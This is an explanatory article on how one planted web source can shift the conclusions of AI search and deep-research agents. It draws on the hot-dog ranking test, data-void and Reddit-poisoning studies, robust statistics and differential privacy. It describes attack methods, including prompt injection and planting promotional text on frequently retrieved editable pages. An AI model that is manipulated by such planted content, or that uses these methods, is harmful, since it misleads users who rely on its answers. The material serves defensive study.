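# How far one planted source can move an AI agent's conclusion

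## What an agent does with many sources and where a planted one enters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. Many people now ask agents the questions they used to type into a search engine, such as which laptop to buy, whether a supplement is safe, or which clinic to choose. An agent reads the pages it finds and returns one conclusion, usually with a few links, whereas a search engine lists the pages and leaves the reader to compare them. Anyone with a stake in the agent's conclusion has a reason to write something for it to find.

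The simplest design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In the basic version, a program fetches documents that match the question once, and a language model answers from them. In a search agent, the model decides whether to search, writes its own queries, and may search again after seeing the first results. A deep-research agent repeats that cycle for much longer and then writes a report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes such agents as converging on one loop (plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize), and according to *AgentIR* (2026) they often run more than 20 rounds of retrieval on a single task. OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research and Gemini Deep Research, which *SearchArt* (2026) lists as prominent examples, are deep-research agents.

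### From publication to conclusion

Suppose a user asks an agent which of three air purifiers, A, B or C, to buy for a bedroom. Magazines have tested them, shops carry customer reviews, and owners have compared them in forums. The maker of C adds one page of its own. That page is a planted item, meaning a source that someone wrote or altered to change the agent's conclusion. It has to pass through five stages before it can affect the user: publication, retrieval, reading, combination with the other sources, and the writing of the answer.

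A planted page changes nothing at the moment it is published, but whoever planted it has already chosen where to put it, such as the company's own site or a Reddit thread that agents tend to cite. The publishers of the surrounding material usually have a motive too. A magazine may earn a commission on every purifier it lists, for example, although it may not care what an agent concludes. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on an analysis of 106,758 AI citations in which 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or paid ties. The analysis comes from someone who sells article placements, so the figures need some caution.

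The model sees the planted page only if the system retrieves it, an event called exposure. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the user's question into search queries, a search backend fetches candidate pages, and a second ranking step scores them for relevance and credibility. The agent's wording affects which pages are found. If it searches for "A versus B", a page about C may never come up. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, places planning and question development before browsing, so the agent has framed its search before it reads any source. *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often* (Rijo, 2026) reported that, in a small trade sample, 21 of 27 first queries contained brands that no user had typed. Those brands reached the answer 68.9% of the time, against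 2.1% for brands that turned up only through retrieval. Brands that a model already knows are probably also the ones that other pages praise, so the gap does not measure the effect of the query alone.

When an agent searches repeatedly, a planted page could influence which other sources the agent reads, even if the page's author wrote none of them. *SearchArt* describes Claude Research as building each retrieval step on earlier findings. If the agent reads a claim on the planted page that purifier A gives off ozone, its next query may be about purifier A and ozone, and that search will favour pages that discuss the problem.

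At the reading stage the model works through the remaining pages, though it is hard to tell from outside how many there are. Across ten AI-search platforms, Liu and colleagues counted between 6.5 citations per question (Qwen) and 52.2 (Grok), with ChatGPT at 12.6. Systems retrieve many more pages than they cite. In Rijo's sample, only 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages were cited. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found a similar proportion when they gave ChatGPT deliberately obscure questions. It cited 229 pages and left another 9,358 that it had retrieved uncited. Neither count measures how much of an uncited page the model took in, so an answer with a dozen links may draw on a dozen sources or on many more.

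The agent then combines what it has read into one recommendation, using a procedure called its aggregation rule. A designer can make the rule explicit, for instance by counting one vote per source or averaging star ratings, so that the planted page counts as much as any other. In most products the rule is implicit. The model writes an answer, and nobody has specified how much weight each page gets. A page full of confident figures might count for more than a short customer review, or for less.

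Guerra and colleagues classify pages by how they appear in an agent's answer. A cited page has both its content and a link in the answer, a used page has only its content, a listed page has only a link, and an absent page has neither. A link is a poor guide to how much a page influenced the answer. *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (Ray, 2026), a search-optimization consultant's account of Google's AI answers, argues that Google appears to have separated which pages it cites from which companies it recommends. A company that publishes a ranking with itself on top may see Google cite the ranking but recommend a competitor ranked lower.

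The event that matters to someone buying an air purifier is adoption, which means that the agent accepts the planted claim in its conclusion. The overall probability of adoption is the product of two factors.

P(planted claim in the conclusion) = P(exposure) × P(adoption, given exposure)

If the agent retrieves the planted page in 40% of runs and adopts its claim in half of those, the claim reaches users in 20% of runs. Handing the page directly to the model measures only how often the model adopts the claim. If experimenters instead publish the page on the live web and check the answers, they measure the product of the two rates, and usually cannot tell which one was low.

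### Three kinds of planted item

The maker of C could invent a laboratory test in which purifier A leaked ozone. An agent can check a false claim like this, at least in principle, because other sources can contradict it.

A promotion is harder to catch when it appears among true claims. The maker of purifier C might publish a round-up of ten purifiers that describes them all accurately but puts C first. A fact-check of the specifications would find no errors, because only the ranking is slanted. Such round-ups are an ordinary marketing format. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain mentioned one estimate that ChatGPT cites a company's self-ranking in about 44% of cases when people ask for the best product of some type.

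The remaining kind is prompt injection, text in the source that the model follows as an instruction instead of weighing as evidence. A sentence on the page might tell the agent to recommend C. If the model complies, the number of honest reviews doesn't matter, because the model hasn't compared them with anything. Defences that count or weigh sources assume that the model treats each source as evidence, so injection calls for separate protection. Liu and colleagues leave injection out of their experiments because they study posts written as normal evidence, which need only an ordinary account on a publishing platform.

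An honest outlier, a sincere source that disagrees with most of the others, is different from all of these. One owner of purifier A reports that it began to rattle after a month, while every other reviewer is content. Her review may match a planted complaint word for word. The two differ in who wrote them and why, and an agent seldom has access to either fact. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that nobody should label a single page as paid promotion without evidence from outside the page. Any rule that discounts lone dissent to stop the maker of C will also discount the honest owner's review.

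### One item among k

The question can now take an exact form. Let S be the set of k sources that reach the model and let f be the aggregation rule, so that f(S) is the conclusion the user would have received. An attacker writes one item, z, which can enter in two ways:

- by addition, so that the agent computes f(S ∪ {z}) from k + 1 sources
- by replacement, so that z takes the place of some true source s and the agent computes f((S \ {s}) ∪ {z}) from k sources.

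The influence of z is the difference between the new conclusion and f(S). Replacement fits when a search tool passes on a fixed number of results, because a planted page in fourth place pushes the former tenth off the list. It also covers someone who edits an existing page. In a simple count, replacing a source can do at least as much damage as adding one. If six reviews favour A and four favour C, adding a planted review for C makes the count six to five, while replacing a review for A with the planted one makes it five to five.

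The planted source z can contain any text. The attacker may know the question, the other sources and the rule, and may choose the text that does the most damage, so the quantity of interest is the largest change that any z could cause. Statisticians have long studied a related quantity, the breakdown point, which is the share of bad data needed to push an estimate arbitrarily far. The attacker cannot control the model, the search engine or the other sources. The attacker is also limited to one source, an assumption that fails if one author can pose as many.

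Real attackers are usually weaker than this. In Guerra and colleagues' threat model, the attacker publishes a page without knowing the user's exact prompt, and can at most spread a phrase that people will later search for. Any limit on what the stronger attacker can do also applies to the weaker one.

### The hot-dog test

The best-known demonstration with a single planted page dates from February 2026. Germain had heard from Lily Ray, the consultant mentioned above, that one article anywhere on the web could change AI tools' answers. He posted a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs on his personal website, which gets little traffic. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he gave himself first place for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. The rest of the list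 mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking. Gemini reproduced the text almost verbatim in its own app and in the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search page. A day is too short to retrain a model, so the page must have come in through live web search, the route described in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). Some early answers included a note that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the post insisting that it was not satire. He recalled in the On Point radio broadcast *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that this seemed to remove the doubt. The false answer kept appearing for weeks.

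Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo left open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page. If Claude had not retrieved the page, the planted item failed because Claude never saw it, and the episode provides no evidence about how Claude judges sources.

Before Germain published his page, Google's search-trend data for the topic was a flat line, and k was zero because no honest ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists existed. The test therefore doesn't measure how far one page can shift a conclusion that rests on many. A majority vote, average or median over one source returns that source's answer, so no aggregation rule could have outvoted the page. To avoid repeating the page's claim, an agent would have had to decline to answer, for instance by requiring a second independent source, or use general knowledge to doubt that such a contest takes place.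 Google's later answer, that no prominent technology journalists are known for competitive hot-dog eating, is in effect such a refusal.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a rival page that put herself first at a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool kept naming Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that this was because his post was no longer the only source. By then there was also a BBC article that repeated the claim in order to debunk it, and a few blog posts. This is one attempt on one topic, but it fits the idea that a planted page has much less influence once other pages address the same question.

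Germain also found commercial cases, including searches for the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and for companies selling gold retirement accounts, in which the AI answers drew on press releases from the firms they praised. These cases are more worrying than the hot-dog case because many people write about those subjects. They are also harder to interpret, because nobody counted how many pages the promoters had placed or how many independent pages the system had read.

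Guerra and colleagues repeated the single-source situation under controlled conditions. They constructed 56 data voids, topics on which little or nothing exists online, and published one fabricated page for each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The planted page surfaced in 31% of the 504 answers. Pages on new sites that the researchers had not submitted to any search engine never surfaced, and excluding them raised the rate to 42.3%. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, only 26.8% included any warning. The surfacing rates count every appearance, so an answer that mentioned the page to cast doubt on it still counts as a success for the attacker. The researchers did not test well-covered topics for comparison, which they describe as difficult to do fairly.

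Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on that comparison, though they planted nine articles per topic instead of one. They put distinctive phrases in the articles and checked each platform's answers for them, starting with the first answer that cited an article. The phrases appeared in 32.2% of answers about an invented concept, but in only 3.5% of answers about an opinion topic that people had already discussed widely. The two cases also differed in topic, type of question and responding platforms, so prior coverage may not account for the whole drop. Of the answers about an invented product, the case closest to the air purifiers, only 4.7% contained the phrases, though 36.4% cited the planted articles. The product was as new to the web as the concept, but the researchers asked for comparisons and buying decisions, and such questions can bring in pages about competing products.

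## How much one bad item can move a mean, a median or a vote

When the aggregation rule is an explicit formula, a designer can calculate the largest change that one planted item could cause, without running an experiment. Statisticians worked out most of the mathematics between the 1960s and the 1980s to deal with data sets that contain a few accidental errors. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, listed measurement blunders, misplaced decimal points and copying errors among the causes, and judged that 5–10% wrong values in a data set was normal.

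The field is called robust statistics, and Hampel credits Peter Huber with its first theoretical breakthrough, in 1964. In Huber's model, an observation is good with high probability and can be anything with some small probability. The measures that grew out of this work are usually calculated for the worst value a bad observation could have, so they also apply when someone chooses that value on purpose.

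### Measuring the effect of one item

Suppose that n sources each supply a number, such as a star rating, and that a rule T turns the n numbers into one. The sensitivity curve describes what happens when one more value, x, joins them. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, a set of university course notes, defines it as

SC(x) = (n + 1) × [T(x₁, …, xₙ, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

The factor n + 1 makes samples of different sizes comparable, since one value among a thousand has less effect than one among ten. If the old mean is m, adding a value x makes the new mean (nm + x)/(n + 1), so the sensitivity curve of the mean is x − m. This is a straight line with no upper or lower limit, so the further x lies from m, the more it moves the mean.

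The influence function, which Hampel introduced, is the large-sample version of the same idea. It replaces the sample with a whole distribution P, mixes in a tiny share s of data located exactly at x (written δₓ), and measures the change per unit of s:

IF(x) = limit, as s → 0, of [T((1 − s)P + sδₓ) − T(P)] / s

In a large sample, one added value moves the estimate by roughly IF(x)/n. Nagy derives the function for the three most familiar rules:

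- For the mean, IF(x) = x − μ, where μ is the mean of P.
- For the median, IF(x) = +1/(2f) if x lies above the median and −1/(2f) if it lies below, where f is the density of the data at the median. Only the side matters, so a value of a million counts no more than one just above the middle.
- The α-trimmed mean drops a share α of the values at each end and averages the rest. Its IF(x) = (x* − W)/(1 − 2α), where x* is x pulled in to the nearest cut-off if it lies beyond one, and W is a constant that equals the centre when the distribution is symmetric.

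An extreme value has some influence on the trimmed mean even when it is dropped. It takes up one of the trimmed places at the end of the list, so the mean now includes a less extreme value that would otherwise have been dropped.

The breakdown point instead measures how much bad data it takes to make an estimate worthless. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather trace the idea to Hampel's work in 1968 and its finite-sample form to David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. The replacement version is k/n, where k is the smallest number of values that someone must replace to push T arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n. For the trimmed mean, *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/n, where ⌊αn⌋ is the number of values discarded at each end. With ten values and 10% trimming, that is 2/10. The median of ten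 values has a breakdown point of 5/10.

About half is also the best that any rule can do if raising every value by some amount raises its result by the same amount. The MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove this with a sample that takes half its values from the honest data and half from a copy of that data shifted far away. The sample could be either dataset with half its values corrupted. A rule that survived 50% corruption would therefore have to return a result close to its results for both datasets, which is impossible because those results are far apart.

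Published figures differ slightly because some authors report the largest share of bad data that a rule tolerates, while others report the smallest share that breaks it. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses the first convention, which gives 0 for the mean and 0.4 for the median of ten values.

### Ten ratings and one bad review

Suppose purifier A has ten honest ratings: 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5. They add up to 42, so the mean is 4.2, and the median is 4. The maker of purifier C then adds one 1-star review. The mean falls to 43/11, or 3.91, while the median, now the sixth of eleven values, is still 4.

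The planted review lowers the 10% trimmed mean by 0.14, which is less than the change in the mean but more than the change in the median. Before the attack, the trimmed mean drops the 3 and one of the 5s, and the other eight ratings average 4.25. Afterwards, it drops the planted 1 and one of the 5s, so the 3 stays in and the average falls to 4.11.

A drop of 0.29 in the mean can change an agent's decision. If the agent recommends only purifiers that score at least 4, one planted review removes A from the list under the mean. Under the median, the maker of C would need eight, because A's nine ratings of 4 or 5 keep the median at 4 or above until then. The median protects less well against planted praise. Four added 5-star reviews are enough to raise it to 4.5, since three of the honest ratings are already 5s.

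### Where the median does worse

Now suppose a purifier that buyers either love or hate has five 1-star and five 5-star ratings. The mean and the median are both 3, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. If one more 1-star review is added, the sixth of the eleven values is a 1, so the median drops from 3 to 1, while the mean drops only to 31/11, or 2.82. The median moves eleven times as far as the mean, even though it has the highest possible breakdown point and the mean has the lowest.

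The gap between the middle values explains the difference. One added item can move the median by at most half the gap between two neighbouring values in the middle of the sorted list. A's middle ratings were all 4s, so the gap was zero. In the divided ratings the gap was 4 stars, and the median moved by half of that. The 1/(2f) term in the influence function likewise grows without limit as the data near the median thin out.

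The median can be unstable even without an attacker. Nagy describes a distribution with half its values between −2 and −1 and the other half between 1 and 2. With an odd number of honest observations, the median falls in whichever group has more members. It keeps switching between the two groups no matter how large the sample gets.

One item can therefore still move the result a long way under a rule with a high breakdown point, which guarantees only that a minority of bad values cannot move the result without limit. In the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, Loh (2023) makes a related point, calling the breakdown point "a very rough notion" because it does not depend on how the data are distributed. More exotic rules can also be robust by breakdown point but not by influence, or the reverse. Nagy gives one example with a breakdown point of about 0.24 in which a single value has unlimited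 influence, and another with a breakdown point of zero in which that influence is limited.

Huber's own estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. The mean is the number T for which the differences xᵢ − T add up to zero. Huber's estimator uses the same condition but limits the size of each difference to c, so a value further than c from T counts as if it were exactly c away. With a very large c this is the mean, and as c shrinks towards zero it approaches the median. Huber (1984) showed in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that a class of rules including this one has a breakdown point of 1/2. The table applies all four rules to both sets of ratings, with c set at 1.5 stars.

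| Rule | Similar ratings, before and after one added 1 | Divided ratings, before and after one added 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.20 → 3.91 | 3.00 → 2.82 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 4.25 → 4.11 | 3.00 → 2.78 |
| Huber's estimator | 4.20 → 4.05 | 3.00 → 2.25 |
| Median | 4.00 → 4.00 | 3.00 → 1.00 |

No rule is best in both columns. A designer who expects most products to have similar ratings might choose the median, but it would help to check first whether the sample is divided.

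### Ratings have limits and prices do not

The mean moved fairly little in these examples because ratings can't go below one star or above five. Adding one rating to n ratings with mean m can move the mean by at most the larger of m − 1 and 5 − m, divided by n + 1. For purifier A, that limit is 3.2/11, or about 0.29 stars, which is how far the 1-star review moved the mean. With a hundred honest ratings and the same mean, the limit would be 3.2/101, or about 0.03 stars. Replacing one of n ratings can move the mean by at most 4/n, which is 0.4 stars for ten ratings.

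Prices, running costs and numbers of reported injuries have no natural upper limit, so one false figure can raise their mean by any amount. If ten shops list a purifier at around $200 and a planted page lists it at $20,000, the mean price becomes about $2,000. Adding more honest shops reduces the effect, but the attacker can offset this by listing a higher price. The median stays within the range of the honest prices. A designer who wants to use the mean can impose a limit, such as treating any price above $500 as $500, but the limit has to be set without using data the attacker can alter.

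Hampel reanalysed a small real data set that shows the effect without any attacker. Textbooks had used it for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Ten patients had taken two sleeping drugs. The difference in extra sleep between the drugs was between 0 and 2.4 hours for nine of them and 4.6 hours for the tenth. The mean difference is 1.58 hours and the median is 1.30. Without the tenth patient the mean would be 1.24, so that patient accounts for about a fifth of it. If someone had misplaced the decimal point and written 46, the mean would have been 5.72, more than any patient's true figure, and the median would still have been 1.30.

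Under the usual definition of the breakdown point, an estimate breaks down only if bad values can push it to infinity. An average of star ratings always stays within the scale, so it never breaks down. Nagy suggests instead counting the bad values needed to move the estimate to the end of the scale, although *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) notes that statisticians have debated whether reaching the boundary should count as breakdown. Oddly, Nagy's version makes the mean of star ratings look more robust than the median. An attacker would have to replace all ten of purifier A's ratings to bring the mean down to 1, but only six to bring the median down to 1.

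Hampel later wrote that "different needs require different definitions" of the breakdown point. For an agent, it might be more useful to count the planted items needed to change the recommendation. For purifier A, with a threshold of 4 stars, it took one planted item under the mean and eight under the median.

### Counting votes

Many questions have answers that can't be averaged, such as which of three purifiers to buy. The simplest rule gives each source one vote and picks the answer with the most votes. Whether one bad source can change the result then depends on the vote margin, which is the top answer's lead over the runner-up.

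An added item can shrink the lead by one, by giving the runner-up another vote. A replaced item can shrink it by two, by moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up. One addition can therefore turn a lead of one into a tie, while one replacement can reverse a lead of one or tie a lead of two, as when six to four became five to five in the earlier example. The top answer stays strictly ahead after r added items if its lead is greater than r, and after r replaced items if its lead is greater than 2r.

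Neither condition includes the total number of sources. A vote of 51 to 49 is as easy to tip as a vote of 6 to 4, because the lead is two in both. Reading more pages helps only if it increases the honest majority's lead, which it normally does when most honest sources agree. If opinion is evenly divided, the lead may stay small however many pages the agent reads.

With three or more options, a planted vote can change the result without making the attacker's favourite win. Suppose five sources prefer A, four prefer B and one prefers C. One more vote can't make C win, but if the maker of C plants a source that favours B, A and B tie, and A might lose the recommendation.

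A vote between two options is a median. If each vote for A counts as 1 and each vote for B as 0, the median is 1 when A has the majority. The divided ratings above were equivalent to a tied vote, which is why one review could move their median so far. The mean of the same zeros and ones is A's share of the vote, and adding one vote to n others changes that share by at most 1/(n + 1). If an agent reported that six of ten sources preferred A, a planted vote for B would change the report to six of eleven. If the agent names only the winner, the user can't tell a close vote from a unanimous one.

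A designer can also require a minimum lead, so that the agent recommends an option only when it leads by at least two votes and otherwise reports that the sources disagree. One planted item can then turn a recommendation into "no clear winner" or the reverse, but changing a recommendation from A to B would take two replacements or four additions. However, this rule makes it easier for an attacker to stop the agent from recommending A at all.

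These counts assume that each source's vote has been read and recorded correctly. Some defences have a language model answer from each source separately and then count the answers, so the vote margin applies. The counts also assume that each party controls only one vote, so they give no protection against one author posing as several.

### What robust rules cost on honest data

A rule that limits the influence of each item also extracts less information from honest ones. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the rule. For normally distributed data, the mean is the best estimator, and the median has an efficiency of 2/π, or about 64%. The median of 100 honest values is about as precise as the mean of 64.

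Much of this loss is avoidable. According to Hampel, the 10% trimmed mean and a version of Huber's estimator are both about 95% efficient on normal data, which amounts to wasting five sources in a hundred. If about 10% of the values come from a distribution with three times the spread, the median becomes more precise than the mean. The mean's efficiency falls to about 70% at that level, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above roughly 95% at every contamination level from zero to 10%.

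These comparisons cover bad values that scatter in both directions. A planted item pushes in one direction, so it adds a bias that does not average out. The median limits this bias well if the genuine data cluster around the middle. A formula in Nagy's notes shows that when 10% of a large sample is bad and all of it lies on one side, the median of otherwise normal data shifts by at most about 0.14 standard deviations, while the mean can shift by any amount.

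Star ratings are not normally distributed. On a five-point scale, the median can also take very few values, so it often fails to separate products that buyers rate differently, a drawback the efficiency figures don't reflect. Six 4s and four 5s have a mean of 4.4, while four 3s, four 4s and two 5s have a mean of 3.8. Both sets have a median of 4, so an agent that compared the purifiers by their medians would call them equal. Trimmed means and Huber's estimator keep more of the difference.

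### Rules with a random element

Every rule so far gives the same answer for the same sources, so changing one item can flip a close vote. A rule that includes some randomness can avoid such jumps. Changing one item then shifts the probability of each answer a little, and the designer can limit that shift.

Differential privacy is the standard way to state such a limit. Computer scientists developed it to protect people whose records are in a database: if changing one person's record hardly affects the output, the output reveals hardly anything about that person. The same inequality limits what one planted record can achieve. In the definition that Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, use, a random rule K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set of outputs S,

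Pr[K(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) is in S]

A smaller ε means a tighter limit. Dwork and Lei also allow a looser version that adds a very small constant δ to the right-hand side.

Suppose that ε is 0.5 and the agent recommends purifier A in 90% of runs and gives some other answer in 10%. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, changing one source can raise that 10% to at most 16.5%, so the agent still recommends A at least 83.5% of the time. Applying the inequality directly to A is also valid, but it guarantees only about 55% (90% divided by 1.65). With several planted items, each change contributes another factor of e^ε, so the best guarantee for A falls to about 55% after three changes and 26% after four.

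A vote can meet this standard if the agent picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(εv/2), where v is the number of votes for that answer. Replacing one vote changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) and the sum of the weights by at most the same factor, so each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.5 and two options, a lead of nine votes gives the leader a 90.5% chance. Moving one vote from the leader to the other option cuts the lead to seven and the chance to 85.2%. If the lead is a single vote, the same change lowers the leader's chance from 56% to 44%, whereas an ordinary majority vote would switch answers every time.

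The random rule improves on an ordinary vote when the vote is close, but does worse when the lead is large. With a lead of nine votes and no attacker, the random rule gives the minority answer in almost one run out of ten. An ordinary vote with that lead would never do so, even if an attacker planted one item.

For numerical answers, the usual method is to add random noise in proportion to the rule's sensitivity divided by ε. Sensitivity is the most that changing one entry could alter the result in any possible database. The mean of ten star ratings has a sensitivity of 0.4, so with ε at 0.5 the noise would put the answer off by 0.8 stars on average, nearly three times the shift that the planted review caused in purifier A's rating. With a thousand ratings, the average error falls to 0.008 stars. Differential privacy therefore suits a shop summarizing thousands of customer reviews much better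 than an agent reading a dozen pages.

The median is hard to protect with noise because one rating can sometimes move it so far. If six buyers give 1 star and five give 5 stars, changing a single 1 to a 5 moves the median from 1 to 5, and the same can happen in a database of any size. Noise large enough to hide that change would obscure the median even for products whose ratings nearly all agree. Evenly divided ratings are unusual, so Dwork and Lei's method, Propose-Test-Release, first checks how many entries would have to change before the median moved noticeably. If the number is large, it releases the median with a little noise. Otherwise it releases nothing. The check must also be private, so that a refusal doesn't reveal anything.

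Dwork and Lei conclude that robust estimators are an "excellent starting point" for private ones, since both limit what a single entry can do. But robustness theorems typically assume that most of the data come from some well-behaved distribution, whereas privacy has to hold for every possible database, which is why the method needs its check. For the median, the check requires that more than about (ln n)² + 2 entries would have to change to move the median. That threshold is about 23 for a hundred sources and just over seven for ten. Changing six of ten values can always move the median, so an agent with ten sources would almost always get a refusal.

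Later work generalized the connection. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2023) gave a way to build a private estimator from a robust one without relying on how the robust one works. Northeastern University's *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* presents a conversion that turns any algorithm robust against adversarial corruption into one that satisfies the strict form of differential privacy, with no δ. It also credits Dwork and Lei with the observation that private algorithms are robust.

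Language models usually choose each word at random from a range of likely ones, but this doesn't make an agent differentially private, because it doesn't limit how far one page can shift the probabilities. A planted page might raise the chance of a recommendation from 5% to 95%. The guarantee of differential privacy holds only when the designer has set the amount of randomness to match the largest effect one source can have.

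## How one item gets into the material an agent reads

The calculations so far assume that the planted item is already among the sources. On the live web, a search tool has to return it first, and the person who planted it can't make that happen. An agent that runs many searches, though, gives the item many chances to appear. If each search independently had a 10% chance of returning it, the chance that 20 searches would return it at least once would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The true figure is probably lower, because searches on one task are similar and tend to miss the same pages. But they also tend to find the same pages, including some that anyone can edit.

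### Pages that keep coming back

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, finding brunch and choosing antivirus software. STORM researches a topic from several perspectives in turn, Co-STORM has several agents discuss it, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics. All three searched Google through a commercial interface and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

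Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, and more than half of those came from Reddit. On such a site, the planted item can be a one-sentence comment added to a page that agents already find.

To identify the most useful pages for an attacker, the researchers defined the recurrence of a page u for an agent A and a set of related questions Q:

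ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)], summed over every question q in Q

Here R(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question q, and the term in brackets is 1 if u is among them and 0 otherwise. A page that comes up for 12 of 16 questions has a recurrence of 0.75. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison cluster, a recurrence of 1. STORM found 163 publicly editable pages that each came up for at least two questions in the same cluster, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these pages, so a single edit to one of those pages could affect users of both systems.

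Some of this overlap comes from how the researchers built the clusters. They chose topics on which people value community advice, and had a language model rephrase each starting question ten times. Reuse is lower when the questions differ more. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that answers from Reddit's own discussions, with 10,000 questions drawn from 20 communities. For questions from the larger communities, the most-reused 1% of posts appeared in only 5.1% of answers. A planted comment may therefore reach many people who ask nearly the same question without reaching people who ask about something else.

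Commercial products differ widely in how much they rely on such pages. On the same 176 questions, Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from publicly written sites, while OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4% (3 of 748). When Goyal and colleagues gave 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search available, Reddit accounted for 0.4% of citations (18 of 4,932). But Liu and colleagues found that Reddit was the most-cited site on both Google AI and Grok. These figures count only citations, not everything the products read.

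### Exposure times adoption

To test an attack without posting anything on the live web, where it could mislead real users, Zhang and colleagues built a program that sits between the agent and its search tool. Whenever a search returned a page they had chosen as a target, the program added promotional text for an invented product or business to the result before passing it to the agent. If no search returned a target page, the agent saw only unaltered results.

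They then counted how many reports named the invented entity. The earlier formula, exposure times adoption, leaves out reports that name it without exposure. With those included, the probability is

P(named) = P(exposed) × P(named, given exposed) + P(not exposed) × P(named, given not exposed)

The second product was zero in every test, because an agent could learn a made-up name only from the planted page. It can't be ignored when the name is real and the model already knows it. To find the effect of a planted page about purifier C, an experimenter would also have to measure how often the agent recommends C without the page.

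The main experiment added about 13 words of planted text to the snippet of roughly 25 words that a search engine shows under a result. The target was the publicly editable page that the agent had retrieved most often in that cluster. Co-STORM received the altered snippet in 60.6% of runs and named the invented entity in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. In one example, a sentence added to a Reddit result led Co-STORM to describe a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin as highly recommended, alongside real ones.

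| Planted text | Agent | Exposure | Adoption, given exposure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet of one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Snippets of three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Full text of three pages | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
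| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

When exposed to the planted claim, STORM adopted it slightly less often than Co-STORM did, but STORM repeated it in more reports overall because it was exposed more often. STORM retrieves about 28 different pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink. Reading more pages can help an agent that counts how many sources support each claim, but these agents don't do that, and the extra reading mainly made STORM more likely to encounter the planted text.

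The full-text rows come from a test that was harder for the attacker, in which agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of planted text at the very end. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet adoption was only 9 to 12 percentage points lower than with snippets from three pages. An agent can still repeat a planted claim after reading fifty or a hundred times as much honest text, so the share of words is a poor measure of influence. The researchers altered three pages for each cluster, so the test does not isolate the effect of a single item.

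### Differences between topics

Some topics were nearly immune because the agents seldom retrieved the same editable page twice. For weight-loss supplements, Co-STORM and OmniThink had no recurring pages, and none of the three agents was exposed to the planted text. At the other extreme, the Comcast cluster had 48 recurring pages for STORM alone.

Adoption also varied: once exposed, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of runs and STORM in all of them. Co-STORM named an invented cryptocurrency in 30% of runs, and STORM never did. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to the American Automobile Association, whereas a language model may be more skeptical of an unknown currency. Each cluster had only about 16 questions, and fewer led to exposure, so each percentage is based on a handful of runs.

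High recurrence in past searches also doesn't guarantee that later searches will return the page, so an attacker who picks a page for its recurrence may still fail to reach the agent. OmniThink had retrieved the same video for every product-comparison question, but in the attack runs on that cluster the agent was never exposed to the planted text.

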